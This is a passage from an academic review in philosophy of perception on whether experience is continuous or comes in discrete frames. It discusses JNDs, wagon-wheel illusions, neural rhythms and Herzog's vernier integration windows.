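In *Noise and Perceptual Indiscriminability* (2005), the philosopher Benj Hellie argued that people perceive colours inexactly because of noise in experience itself, which shows up in how the colours look. Block, in *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision*, similarly holds that the same object can look different in size, speed or contrast at different times, even from the same viewpoint and with the same degree of attention. He bases this on random variation in the visual system's response.

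Some noise must arise before experience, since photons reach the eye at random. But the brain may average much of it away before it affects how anything looks. A grey card does not seem to flicker when someone stares at it. This could be because the brain averages out the noise, or because the person's experience of the card does flicker, but too slightly for them to notice.

A smooth psychometric function does not settle the question of quality grain, because the noise could arise at different stages. If it comes before a stage that rounds brightness to the nearest step, experience could be granular. The same function would result if experience varied continuously and the noise came later. The spacing of values in signal detection theory does not reveal the spacing of experiences either. Tanner observed that the standard analysis also works for lopsided distributions, as long as stretching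 or squeezing the scale would make them normal.

### Block and Fink on the precision of experience

Block and the philosopher Sascha Fink disagree about whether the JND measures the precision of experience. Block uses "precision" for the range of values that a representation attributes to something. Representing a man as between 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 10 tall is more precise than representing him as between 5 feet 6 and 6 feet. Block distinguishes precision from how much representations vary from one occasion to the next, which noise affects.

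The dispute began with Block's argument that experience can be more precise than the representation underlying it. He relies on cases in which two patches look the same in the corner of the eye but different when viewed directly. He holds that the peripheral experience must be less precise. Fink, in *Phenomenal Precision and Some Possible Pitfalls*, finds the argument promising but thinks it needs a way to estimate how precise an experience is.

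Fink suggests using discrimination to gauge how imprecise an experience is. His example is pain from heat on the skin, with the heat measured in millicalories per second per square centimetre. People cannot reliably tell the pain at 480 from the pain at 640, but they can tell it from the pain at 660. Fink infers that the experience at 480 must cover at least the range up to 640. The just-noticeable difference (JND) therefore sets a minimum for the experience's imprecision.

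Signal detection theory makes this inference doubtful. If a difference of 180 gives 75% correct in a two-choice test, and d' grows in proportion to the difference, a difference of 160 gives about 73%. People who score 73% still distinguish the two pains, though they fall short of the score the experimenter chose to define the threshold.

Block objects to the JND for another reason. As he argued earlier, two experiences may differ without the person being able to tell. He is willing to define precision as how much a stimulus can change, in ideal conditions, without changing the experience. But he rejects any test of sameness that relies on noticing or discrimination, and he admits that he cannot define "ideal conditions" without circularity. His definition avoids the problem with the JND, but it gives experimenters no way to measure precision.

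Fink also doubts that the precision of experience can vary unless people sometimes see a colour as red without seeing it as any particular shade. If every experience of red is of some exact shade, all of them seem equally precise. Block accepts that experiences without an exact shade are possible. The philosopher Andrew Lee's model, which represents experienced qualities as regions instead of points, would also allow them.

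Precision could also vary because experience has coarser steps in some places than in others. Fink imagines someone who can experience a hundred shades of crimson at the centre of vision but only twenty at the edge. He compares this to a digital picture with 16,777,216 available colours beside one with 64. A light that slowly changed colour at the edge of vision should then appear to change in steps, but Fink says it looks smooth. To keep the proposal, he would have to add that people cannot introspect finely enough to notice the steps. He knows of no evidence that would show whether the imprecision lies in experience or in introspection.

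## The view that perception runs in frames

If people cannot introspect finely enough to notice steps in colour, they may also miss steps in time. But temporal grain should still have effects that experimenters can test for. People should make characteristic errors in judging whether two events happened together, and they should misperceive movements that repeat at close to the brain's own frame rate.

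### Moments, system states and snapshots

In 1947 Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch proposed that the cortex scans its input in cycles. In their model, one layer of nerve cells sends impulses to a second layer, which averages or otherwise combines everything that arrives during a cycle. They linked the cycle to the alpha rhythm, brain activity that oscillates at about 8 to 13 cycles a second and is strongest over the back of the head. Stroud developed this idea into his theory of the psychological moment.

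According to White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, Stroud thought that combining the input destroys any record of when each part arrived, so everything within a moment seems simultaneous and people have to infer movement from differences between moments. In 1956 Stroud put the length of a moment at about 100 milliseconds, with a range from 50 or less to 200. He believed that a film seems to move as long as each moment contains at least one of its pictures. At 24 pictures a second, a moment of 100 milliseconds contains two or three.

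Stroud drew on studies of reaction times, brightness matching and how well people understand speech through bursts of noise. He also used Békésy's finding that the faintest audible level of a low tone changes in steps as its frequency changes. Stroud reproduced the steps' positions by assuming that hearing adds up sound over 106 milliseconds, though he was fitting results he already knew.

The German psychologist Ernst Pöppel proposed much shorter units, "system states" of about 30 milliseconds. People need a gap of roughly that length to tell which of two events came first, and Pöppel argued that the gap is similar for sights, sounds and touches. If the brain ignores order within a system state, it would also be able to treat the flash and bang of an explosion as one event when they reach it at different times. The times can differ because sound travels more slowly than light, while the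 eye takes longer than the ear to turn its input into nerve impulses. White notes that hardly anyone else has proposed a single frame for all of perception.

In a 2003 article, VanRullen and Koch suggested that conscious perception might stay constant within snapshots that vary in duration. Oscillations within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus deep in the brain, could produce these snapshots.

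### What frames predict

A perceptual frame is an interval within which everything perceived counts as simultaneous. Frames follow one another, and people can perceive two events as successive only if the events fall in different frames.

The rule that nothing within a moment seems to take any time is easy to break by accident. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed people one shape running into another. If the second shape moved off within 56 milliseconds, the first seemed to launch it. With a delay of 56 to 140 milliseconds, the second shape seemed to leave late or to stick to the first for a while. In 1964 Tim Shallice used these results to estimate that a moment lasts about 100 milliseconds. He assumed that the shapes seem to stick when their contact fills a whole moment. White objects that contact filling just one moment would seem to take no time, so it could not look like sticking.

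In *Perceptual Cycles* (2016), VanRullen allows that a frame may contain motion or pitch as a fixed attribute, so it need not resemble a still photograph. He also thinks that events arriving too late for one frame enter the next one, so people do not miss them.

These rules predict how often people will see two brief flashes as successive. Suppose each frame lasts for a time T, and the second flash comes a time t after the first. The flashes arrive at random with respect to the frames, so the first is equally likely to fall anywhere in its frame. The second falls in the next frame only if the first came during the last t milliseconds of its own. For any gap no longer than a frame, this gives

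P(different frames) = t / T

With frames of 100 milliseconds, flashes 40 milliseconds apart fall in different frames 40% of the time. Flashes 100 milliseconds apart always do.

The main alternative is a sliding window, an interval of integration that moves continuously with time and has no fixed boundaries. Alan Allport called it the "travelling moment" when he compared it with frames in 1968. Two flashes look simultaneous whenever the gap between them is shorter than the window. If the window always lasted 50 milliseconds, observers would switch abruptly, at a gap of 50 milliseconds, from never seeing the flashes as successive to always seeing them that way. If the window's length varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the change would be gradual. The table shows how often observers would see the flashes as successive in each case.

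| Gap between flashes | Frames of 100 ms | Constant window of 50 ms | Variable window averaging 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| 40 ms | 40% | 0% | 37% |
| 60 ms | 60% | 100% | 63% |
| 80 ms | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| 100 ms | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The curves predicted by frames and by a variable window never differ by more than about 5 percentage points, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for frames, as it was for the neural quantum.

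Knowing when each frame begins would help much more. With a gap of 40 milliseconds, the flashes share a frame whenever the first comes in the frame's first 60 milliseconds, and otherwise fall in different frames. An experimenter who could follow the frames by recording a brain rhythm could therefore predict the observer's answer on every trial. A faster rhythm should also separate the same two flashes more often, putting them in different frames 32% of the time at 8 frames a second and 52% at 13.

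Three flashes at 40-millisecond intervals would also distinguish the theories. If perception runs in frames, and the first flash shares a frame with the second and the second with the third, then all three are in the same frame and must look simultaneous. With a sliding window of 50 milliseconds, each flash would look simultaneous with the next, but the first and third would not look simultaneous, because they are 80 milliseconds apart.

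### Wheels that seem to turn backwards

The best-known evidence for frames comes from an illusion familiar from films. Suppose a camera takes 24 pictures a second of a wheel turning so that 18 spokes pass a fixed point each second. Between pictures, each spoke moves three quarters of the way to the next spoke's position. The spokes all look alike, so viewers match each one to the nearest spoke in the next picture, which is a quarter of a gap behind, and the wheel seems to turn backwards. If 24 spokes pass each second, it seems to stand still. Engineers call this sampling error aliasing.

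Purves, Paydarfar and Andrews (1996), in *The wagon wheel illusion in movies and reality*, reported that wheels seen directly in continuous light can also seem to turn backwards. J. F. Schouten had noticed the effect in the 1960s. Purves and his colleagues suggested that people normally see motion "by processing a series of visual episodes", as they do when watching films. A rotating drum produced the same illusion even though observers could see only its front. The illusion depended on how often parts of the pattern passed a fixed point. In Discover's *Movie Vision*, Purves called the similarity to film suggestive but said that the question needed much more research.

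*The wagon-wheel illusion in continuous light* (Andrews and Purves, 2005) describes several ways in which this illusion differs from the one in films. In continuous light, the illusion can take many seconds or a few minutes to appear. It then alternates with the true motion, which people see most of the time. It occurs only when about 2 to 20 spokes pass each second, and the wheel never seems to stand still. This last difference is hard to reconcile with a simple comparison to a camera, because a wheel should seem to freeze whenever its spokes pass at the sampling rate.

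VanRullen, Leila Reddy and Koch measured the illusion in *Attention-driven discrete sampling of motion perception* (2005). Observers reported it most often when the pattern repeated about 10 times a second, however wide the spokes were. The peak was the same when the movement was visible only through differences in contrast, not brightness. When observers did another task at the same time, the illusion almost disappeared. A peak at 10 fits a sampling rate of about 13 a second, because the spokes would then move about three quarters of a gap between samples and appear a quarter of a gap behind, as in the film example.

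The same researchers also recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Activity at about 13 cycles a second weakened before the wheel seemed to reverse and strengthened before the true motion returned. These changes predicted the direction of the next switch better than chance. *A motion illusion reveals the temporally discrete nature of visual awareness* locates the signal over the right parietal lobe, a region that helps direct attention to events in time. VanRullen, Pascual-Leone and Battelli (2008) found in *The Continuous Wagon Wheel Illusion and the 'When' Pathway* that magnetic stimulation of this region weakened the illusion, while stimulation of the left side did not.

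The strongest part of the case for frames is that the two estimates agree on 13 a second. But activity near this frequency generally changes with attention, and so does the illusion. The EEG signal could therefore reflect a change in attention rather than the rhythm that samples the wheel.

### Snapshots or rivalry

Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman proposed in 2004 that the illusion comes from rivalry between neurons rather than from snapshots. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and the person sees them alternately. Kline and his colleagues found that the lengths of the illusory reversals followed the same kind of statistical distribution as the alternations in binocular rivalry. They argued that long viewing makes the neurons that signal the wheel's true direction less responsive. Neurons for the opposite direction, which the wheel also excites weakly, then sometimes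 determine which direction the person sees.

A wheel can excite both kinds of neuron because its spokes are alike. In a standard model, the Reichardt detector, a motion-sensitive cell compares a delayed signal from one point in the visual field with the current signal from a neighbouring point. A spoke moving from left to right excites a rightward detector, which delays the signal from the left point. But the next spoke may reach the left point just as a leftward detector receives its delayed signal from the right point. That detector then responds as if a single spoke had moved from right to left.

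Andrews and Purves objected that these detectors are tuned to speed, whereas the illusion depends on how many spokes pass each second. The two sides exchanged letters about this in *Illusory motion reversal in tune with motion detectors* (2005). Holcombe's side replied, as *Reichardt Detectors and Illusory Motion Reversal* (2006) summarises, that only the subunits of a Reichardt detector are tuned to speed. The full detector is tuned to the number of spokes that pass each second, so it could explain the peak near 10 spokes per second. The detector compares separate points in space but works continuously in time.

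Kline and his colleagues also showed observers two objects side by side, rotating in the same way. The objects usually seemed to reverse independently, whereas they should have seemed to reverse at once if the brain took snapshots of the whole scene. Andrews and Purves accept this result but reply that the brain may sample each object separately. Objects in a scene often move at different speeds and in different directions, so separate tracking would be useful. The effect of the distracting task also suggests that the sampling depends on attention.

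Macdonald, Cavanagh and VanRullen tested this reply in *Attentional sampling of multiple wagon wheels* (2014). Observers watched one to four rotating patterns and counted how often any of them reversed. The patterns sometimes really did reverse, so the experimenters treated only the extra reversals as illusory. If attention samples the patterns in turn, it samples each one less often when there are more of them, so the illusion should peak at a lower rate. The rivalry explanation gives no reason to expect this.

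The peak fell when there were more patterns. An early analysis put the sampling rate at about 13 per second for one pattern and 7 for four. This supports the attention account, although the rate would have fallen to just over 3 if attention had sampled the four patterns strictly in turn.

Arnold, Pearce and Marinovic (2014), in *Illusory motion reversals and feature tracking analyses of movement*, reject both snapshots and motion aftereffects as explanations. They propose that people track a wheel by attending to particular features. Attention cannot keep up with features that change more than about 10 times a second, so people sometimes mistake one spoke for its neighbour. They found that reversals peaked at 10 changes a second for patterns that differed in brightness, but at 5 for red and green patterns of equal brightness. A single frame rate for vision could not produce both peaks.

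White adds that even at its peak in the 2005 experiment, the illusion occurred on no more than 30% of trials. It also takes at least 14 seconds of viewing to develop, which is hard to explain if the brain is sampling all the time. VanRullen and his colleagues reply that other motion-sensing systems still detect the true direction, and usually determine what people see. This could also explain why the wheel never seems to freeze. But people also see reversals in patterns that do not repeat regularly, where sampling should not make them confuse one spoke with the next.

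The idea that attention samples objects separately fits the results with several wheels, but it gives up much of the frame theory. If each wheel has its own series of samples, events on different wheels don't share a frame that would make them count as simultaneous.

### Lines that jitter and patches that jump

In other illusions, people seem to see the steps themselves. When a shape that differs from its background in brightness moves smoothly with a coloured line inside it, the line can appear to jitter 10 or 11 times a second. Researchers have since linked the rate of the jitter to each person's alpha rhythm. One explanation is that the visual system tracks colour and brightness separately, and that its two estimates of position drift apart until it resets them, which makes the line seem to jump.

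In the flickering wheel illusion, a still wheel with 30 to 40 spokes, seen from the corner of the eye, appears to flicker at its centre about 10 times a second. Alpha activity is stronger when the flicker is strongest. VanRullen takes this as a sign that brain rhythms can create an experience as well as modify one. But the flicker could be a smooth rise and fall in brightness, so the illusion does not show that experience is divided into frames.

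Nakayama, Motoyoshi and Sato (2018), in *Discretized Theta-Rhythm Perception Revealed by Moving Stimuli*, made a smoothly moving patch appear to jump at a slower rate. The patch was a window with blurred edges, through which observers saw light and dark stripes. When the window slid across the screen while the stripes stayed still or drifted the other way, the patch seemed to advance in flickering snapshots. The effect disappeared when the window had sharp edges.

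Three observers estimated the rate of the jumps by comparing it with a flickering spot. The window's speed ranged from 1.25 to 8 degrees of visual angle per second, but 91% of the estimates were between 3 and 8 jumps a second. The jumps therefore tended to be longer when the window moved faster, which suggests grain in time rather than in space.

In another experiment, the same observers counted the jumps. When the difference in speed between the window and the stripes varied fivefold, each person's apparent jump rate varied by a factor of about 1.6. Nakayama and his colleagues argue that this rules out the kind of resetting that might explain the jittering line, because a larger difference in speed should have caused more frequent resets. But the rate did rise slightly with the difference, and three observers are too few to establish that it is nearly constant.

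They suggest that attention combines a patch's position with its pattern periodically, at the rate of the theta rhythm, a slower brain rhythm that they place at 3 to 8 cycles a second. They did not vary attention to test this. If they are right, the brain must usually hide the steps or produce them only when its signals conflict, because most movement looks smooth.

People who have taken LSD sometimes see a moving object followed by a trail of separate copies. In *Visual Trails* (2011), Dubois and VanRullen suggest that the copies are past snapshots that normally stay hidden from consciousness. VanRullen puts their rate at about 15 a second. He also considers another explanation, that drugs such as LSD make weak brain oscillations strong enough to see. In that case, the drugs would be adding the trails to perception rather than revealing hidden snapshots.

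### From snapshots to many rhythms

In 2003, VanRullen and Koch thought that hard evidence for discrete perception was lacking but that no one could rule it out. In 2016, VanRullen listed 61 studies of vision and 28 of other senses, or combinations of senses, that reported perceptual rhythms. He concluded that vision "may well be discrete after all".

But he no longer expected to find a single rhythm that samples all of perception. The reported rhythms clustered around 10 and 7 cycles a second. He tentatively linked the faster ones to sensory processing and the slower ones to attention. If attention alternates between two objects, it would return to each one 3 or 4 times a second, which could explain why some experiments find rhythms at that rate. He also admitted that most of the effects were small and that researchers may have left negative results unpublished.

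Each cycle also carries information from earlier ones, so the cycles are not independent snapshots. When people watch a light that varies randomly in brightness, the brain's response to each change can echo at about 10 cycles a second, sometimes for more than a second. VanRullen suggests that this carry-over, together with the brain's ability to connect separate positions into apparent motion, may be why experience seems continuous.

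His 2016 review also redefines "discrete." He distinguishes rhythmic perception, in which the brain processes stimuli better at some points in a cycle than at others, from discrete perception, in which the cycle also determines which events seem simultaneous. But he regards the difference as one of degree, because a rhythm in processing can also alter perceived timing.

Suppose a bright flash takes 50 milliseconds to reach awareness at the best point in a 100-millisecond cycle and 65 at the worst (the numbers are invented). Two flashes 50 milliseconds apart are half a cycle apart. If the first comes at the worst point and the second at the best, they reach awareness only 35 milliseconds apart. If the first comes at the best point and the second at the worst, the gap is 65 milliseconds. An observer might see the flashes as simultaneous in the first case and successive in the second.

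This example supports VanRullen's claim that rhythmic processing can mimic frames. It also makes the evidence for frames harder to interpret, because the delay can vary smoothly over the cycle, with no boundary between one frame and the next. Evidence that perceived timing depends on a rhythm therefore does not show that experience comes in separate units.

Later work has not always distinguished discrete frames from rhythmic sampling. *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* (2021) calls discrete perception a leading view again. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception* (2026) has a section headed "Perception is discretized by neural oscillations", but one of the findings it describes there is a link between brain rhythms and the detection of faint stimuli. That link is evidence of rhythmic sampling, which can occur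 with or without frames.

Chota and VanRullen tried to show an effect on timing in *Visual Entrainment at 10 Hz Causes Periodic Modulation* (2019). They used the flash-lag illusion, in which a flash beside a moving object seems to lag behind it. When they showed observers a ring whose brightness varied 10 times a second, the apparent lag grew and shrank at the same rate. They took this as causal evidence for a "hard" version of discrete perception, in which brain rhythms alter perceived time as well as sensitivity. But a delay that varied smoothly with the rhythm could produce the same result.

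## The view that discrete percepts follow continuous unconscious processing

Experience could come in separate units even if no brain rhythm marks them off. Herzog and colleagues propose that the brain unconsciously analyses sensory input almost continuously and with fine timing. In their view, the results then become conscious together, at separate moments that come at irregular intervals.

### Labels for colour, motion and duration

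Their example is a slanted green line that appears on a screen for 50 milliseconds. In the first stage of their model, separate detectors register the line's color, slant and duration. This stage can take up to 400 milliseconds. In the second stage, the person becomes conscious of all these features at once. The person therefore doesn't see the line while it is on the screen, and the experience of it need not last 50 milliseconds. The percept contains the duration as a value, just as it contains a hue. Detectors similarly supply a direction and a speed for motion, so the person can experience movement without consciously following the object from point to point.

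Herzog and colleagues compare this to a digital watch, which counts the rapid vibrations of a quartz crystal but changes its display only once a minute. They suggest that a percept arises when, and only when, unconscious processing settles into an attractor, a stable pattern of activity that a network tends to reach from many starting points. The attractor might itself be the conscious state, or it might trigger a signal that makes its content conscious.

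On this view, the delay before a conscious percept gives the brain time to resolve ambiguous input. In a football match, for example, the images of 22 moving players keep crossing on the retina, and infinitely many arrangements of the players in depth would produce the same images. The brain finds the most plausible arrangement during the delay, and people see only that one.

The two-stage model also explains two findings that are hard for simple snapshot theories to reconcile. People can see apparent motion between two stimuli that appear only 3 milliseconds apart, a difference that snapshots taken every 40 milliseconds would miss. But two disks that appear about 40 milliseconds apart can look simultaneous, which would be odd if the snapshots were much more frequent. In the two-stage model, these are the limits of different unconscious detectors, and neither measures how long a percept lasts.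 Pöppel's 30-millisecond units would therefore apply to the first stage, not to experience. The model has this advantage only over the simplest snapshot theories, though, since VanRullen's frames can also contain motion as a fixed attribute.

### Colour phi and fused stimuli

The main evidence for the model comes from postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. The best-known case is colour phi, which Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied in the 1970s. A red spot flashes, then a green spot flashes a short distance away. *The Logic of Appearance* describes a version in which each flash lasts about 150 milliseconds, with a gap of about 50 milliseconds between them. Observers report a single spot that moves across and abruptly turns green about halfway. The best timing and spacing vary between viewers, and *The color phi phenomenon* notes that people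 can also see a mix of the two colours. Observers can't know the green spot's colour or position until it appears, so the brain must construct the halfway change afterwards.

In other experiments, two stimuli merge. When a green disk replaces a red one after 20 milliseconds, people see one yellow disk. Herzog's group mostly uses verniers, which are pairs of vertical bars, one above the other, with the lower bar shifted slightly left or right. If a second vernier with the opposite offset quickly follows the first, people see a single vernier whose bars are almost in line.

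Scharnowski et al. (2009), in *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, tested how long this merging takes. They showed two opposite verniers for 60 milliseconds in total, with the offsets adjusted beforehand so that observers' answers matched each vernier equally often. They then applied a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex at different times. Observers more often reported the direction of the second vernier after early pulses and that of the first after later pulses. Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, put the last effective pulses at 370 milliseconds after the first vernier appeared. Herzog and colleagues give 400 milliseconds, and *Invisibility and interpretation* gives 420. According to *Long-lasting visual integration of form, motion, and color*, flashes of light can alter the merging of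 verniers, motion and colours in much the same way.

The brain must keep separate traces of the two verniers for several hundred milliseconds, because a late pulse can still favour one of them. Herzog and colleagues conclude that observers have no conscious percept of the verniers until the brain has merged them. But the pulse might instead change an experience that has already begun, or the memory of it.

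The experiment also does not show how often percepts occur. Each percept could take 400 milliseconds to form even if a new one appeared every 50 milliseconds. To show that percepts are few and separate, an experimenter would have to show that the periods of integration do not overlap.

### Windows of up to 450 milliseconds

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, tried to show this with a display called sequential metacontrast. A vertical line appears in the centre of a screen for 20 milliseconds. Pairs of lines then appear on either side of it, one pair about every 40 milliseconds, each further out than the last. Observers see two streams of lines moving apart, but they don't see the central line, because the later lines mask it. If the central line is a vernier, with its upper and lower halves slightly out of line, this offset seems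 to belong to the moving stream, even though all the later lines are straight.

The researchers adjusted the offsets so that observers correctly reported the direction of a single offset about 75% of the time. They then added an opposite offset later in the stream. If the two offsets combined, they would cancel out, and observers would report each direction half the time.

In the first experiment, which had ten observers, the offsets cancelled when they were 290 or 450 milliseconds apart, but at 570 milliseconds observers reported the later one. The researchers then explained the display and asked only for the direction of the first offset. None of the ten could give it at 290 milliseconds, and about half could at 450 milliseconds. People therefore cannot avoid combining the offsets within a window whose length varies from person to person.

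Later experiments tested whether the window has fixed boundaries. The table shows the results for pairs of opposite offsets, with times measured from when the central line appeared.

| Times of the two offsets | Time between them | Did they combine? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 330 ms | 330 ms | Yes |
| 0 and 490 ms | 490 ms | No |
| 50 and 210 ms | 160 ms | Yes |
| 330 and 490 ms | 160 ms | No |

The last two rows matter most. Both pairs of offsets were 160 milliseconds and the same screen distance apart, but only the earlier pair combined. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues explain this by a boundary at around 450 milliseconds. When a stream contained offsets at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the middle one combined with the first, although it was closer in space and time to the last. Observers could still report the last one separately.

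In another experiment, offsets at 490, 610 and 770 milliseconds combined with one another but not with earlier ones, as if a second window had opened when the first closed. This is evidence against the explanation that late offsets are simply harder to combine, and a continuously sliding window would not produce this pattern.

Each main analysis had only eight to ten observers. The researchers also excluded two of the eleven people in the test with three offsets. The test required the offsets at 0 and 330 milliseconds to combine, and for these two people they did not. Excluding them was reasonable, but their results show that not everyone had the same boundary.

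The group also built a computer model of the task that assigns +1 to an offset in one direction, −1 to an offset in the other, and 0 to a straight line. The model stores a trace of each line and adds up the traces only when the window closes. Opposite offsets then sum to about zero, so the model's answer is random. A window of 425 milliseconds reproduced nearly all the results, although the model needed 475 milliseconds for observers with longer windows. An ordinary decision model produces an answer once it has enough evidence, so the first offset would determine the answer before the second appeared.

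If each window produces one percept, windows of 290 to 450 milliseconds give roughly two or three percepts a second. A 2018 conference abstract by the group, *Quasi-Continuous Unconscious Processing precedes Discrete Conscious Perception*, describes consciousness as occurring only every half second.

It is less clear that these windows divide the whole of experience. Offsets in one stream don't combine with offsets in the other, and they stop combining within a stream if some of the lines are removed so that the movement looks interrupted. A window might therefore belong to one moving object. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that showing a ring during the stream does not close the window. Windows also vary in length, which *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence* attributes to how much the visual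 system has to process. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues say that they do not yet know how windows start in natural scenes, which seldom follow a blank screen.

### From postdiction to discreteness

The argument from these experiments to discrete experience can be set out in steps:

1. A later stimulus changes how observers report an earlier one.
2. The reports are accurate. Observers did not first experience the earlier stimulus in some other way and then lose that experience.
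3. So they did not experience the earlier stimulus until the later one had taken effect.
4. If experience were continuous, observers would experience the stages of integration one after another.
5. They experience only the finished result.
6. So the experience of the whole interval arises at once, after the interval has ended.

The first three steps establish a delay, but a delayed experience can still be continuous. Some broadcasters delay live television by several seconds so that an editor can remove swear words. Viewers still see an unbroken programme, even though what happens after a given moment can affect how that moment is shown.

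The fourth step is meant to rule this out. Herzog and colleagues argue that if the brain simply blurred its input over time, people would see the first vernier, then a mixture, then the second vernier. Instead, they see one unchanging vernier. This is good evidence against a continuous stream of experience that includes partly processed input. But experience could still be continuous if the brain finished its processing first, as the television editor finishes the work before transmission.

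Postdiction alone therefore does not support discrete experience over delayed continuous experience. The boundary at 450 milliseconds is better evidence for discreteness. If the brain edited each moment using the next 450 milliseconds of input, the offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds should have combined. A defender of continuity would have to say that the brain edits in batches. Experience could still be continuous in that case, just as a broadcaster can edit a programme scene by scene and transmit it without breaks. The batches would then be a feature of processing, and it would take a further argument to show that they are also a feature of experience.

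A long delay is hard to accept on either account. Michel (2020), in *The unconscious lag between reality and conscious perception*, notes that a baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds. If conscious perception takes 400 milliseconds, the batter hits the ball before consciously seeing it leave the pitcher's hand. Michel suggests that prediction may shorten the delay in ordinary life, since the world is usually more predictable than a stream of verniers. Hogendoorn (2021) combines prediction with postdiction and proposes that the brain represents a timeline instead of a single point in time.

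### Experiences that memory might erase

The second step, that reports are accurate, is open to a different objection. In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne compared two explanations of colour phi, which they called Stalinesque and Orwellian. The Stalinesque explanation, named after Stalin's show trials, is that the brain invents the movement before the observer is conscious of anything. The Orwellian explanation, named after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is that the observer sees a still red spot and then a still green one, but a false memory of movement immediately replaces that experience.

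The observer would give the same report with equal confidence in both cases. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that at such short intervals there is no fact about which explanation is right. Dennett used colour phi to support his Multiple Drafts model, in which the brain keeps revising several versions of events and there is no single moment when one becomes conscious. This is a problem for the two-stage model as well as its rivals, because the two-stage model requires a definite moment when the percept becomes conscious.

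VanRullen defends a version of the memory explanation in a review for Inference (2022). He suggests that the brain forms a percept about every 100 milliseconds, and that new events can overwrite each percept for roughly the next 500 milliseconds, while memory is still consolidating it. He cites an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice, and most did not notice the switch. The comparison has a weakness, because people pointed at the face they preferred, which is independent evidence that they saw it, and there is no similar evidence that observers of the line streams ever saw the first offset on its own.

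In a fuller reply, Michel and Doerig argue that the common reasons people miss things, such as inattention, peripheral vision and having too much to remember, do not explain the line experiments. Observers attend to a simple display at the centre of vision and answer immediately, yet they cannot report the separate offsets even when they know that there are several and where to look. They are not just being cautious about claiming to have seen something, because the test requires them to name a direction and they do no better than chance. Anyone who says that they still experienced each offset must accept that healthy, attentive people can have experiences that they have no means of reporting.

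Michel and Doerig add that this would undermine some theories whose supporters might want to use it. According to the local recurrence theory, people become conscious of a stimulus when signals pass back and forth within the visual areas, about 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appears. Part of the evidence comes from masking, where a second stimulus makes the first one invisible and is thought to interrupt those signals. Supporters of the theory trust observers who say they did not see the masked stimulus, so they have no obvious reason to distrust observers who cannot report the first vernier.

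This is a strong argument against using the memory explanation selectively. It doesn't refute the explanation, because even an attentive observer couldn't name the direction of an experience that vanished from memory within half a second. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig themselves grant in *All in Good Time* (2020) that they cannot rule out conscious contents too brief to report or remember.

### The exchange with Fekete and colleagues

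*In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) argued that all the evidence for discrete percepts is compatible with continuous experience, and that the brain could not produce such percepts quickly enough. *Building perception block by block* (Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog, 2019) was a reply. Both articles predate the experiments on line streams.

Fekete and colleagues accept that perception depends on later events, but say that a continuously updated sliding window would explain this. Doerig and colleagues reply with an example of apparent motion. On the sliding-window account, the observer should see a still disk while the window contains only the first disk, movement while it contains both, and a second still disk once the first has dropped out. But people see one moving disk, with no still disk before or after it.

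The reply works against a window that displays whatever it contains, but not against the smoothing model that Fekete and colleagues also mention. That model waits about 100 milliseconds, then estimates what was happening at each moment from what came before and after it, so it could represent the first disk as the start of a movement. A 100-millisecond delay would be long enough for colour phi if the spot seems to move only during the 50-millisecond gap between the flashes. Fekete and colleagues add that discreteness doesn't explain why the colour changes abruptly while the position and shape change smoothly, though they admit that continuity doesn't explain it either.

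Most scientists assume that experience supervenes on the brain, meaning that experience cannot differ unless the brain does. Fekete and colleagues argue that a single brain state therefore cannot produce the experience of a moving disk. If the disk seems to change position while the brain state stays the same, experience changes without a change in the brain, which violates supervenience. If experience stays the same too, the person is not really experiencing movement. A discrete theory would therefore need a new brain state for each experienced position. Ten positions in a 350-millisecond display would require about 29 states a second.

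Doerig and colleagues agree that different percepts need different brain states, but they deny that perceiving a change requires the brain state to change over time. One unchanging state can represent a whole movement from left to right, and a different state can represent a faster one. Michel likewise says that a person can feel one event follow another without the feelings themselves occurring one after another.

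This answers the objection about supervenience, which requires only that the same brain state always goes with the same experience. But it leads Doerig and colleagues to say that the experience of motion only seems to extend in time, and they place themselves close to illusionism, the view that experience lacks the special qualities it seems to have. They treat the dispute as one between illusionists and realists about those qualities. They may not need to go so far, because some philosophers who are not illusionists also hold that a momentary experience can present a stretch of time.

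**Attractors.** Fekete and colleagues also doubt that networks of nerve cells can switch between stable states (attractors) fast enough. They started with recordings of an awake monkey's primary visual cortex responding to a striped pattern shown for 50 milliseconds. From these they calculated how the same tissue would respond to a signal that switched between levels. The calculated activity moved in clear steps when the signal switched at 2 cycles a second, but the steps disappeared at 20 cycles a second. The calculation assumed that responses simply add together, which real networks may not do.

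A visual percept includes fine detail and whole objects, so its attractor would have to span many brain areas. But signals can take up to 20 milliseconds to travel between connected areas, which makes it hard for all the areas to settle together. Fekete and colleagues also expect that widespread attractors would make the waking brain more synchronised than the anaesthetised brain, but the opposite is true.

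Doerig and colleagues reply that the argument about speed depends on a rate of about 30 updates a second, which their model does not require. They are right, and the monkey data even help their case, since the calculated activity could switch cleanly at a rate close to the one they propose. However, they do not answer the points about synchrony or about delays between brain areas.

**Multiplexing.** A person may be watching a film, following its dialogue and feeling the pressure of a chair all at once. Fekete and colleagues argue that these contents change at different times. If twenty contents each updated 2.5 times a second on separate schedules, some part of experience would change every 20 milliseconds on average. It would then be hard to say how such an experience differed from a continuous one.

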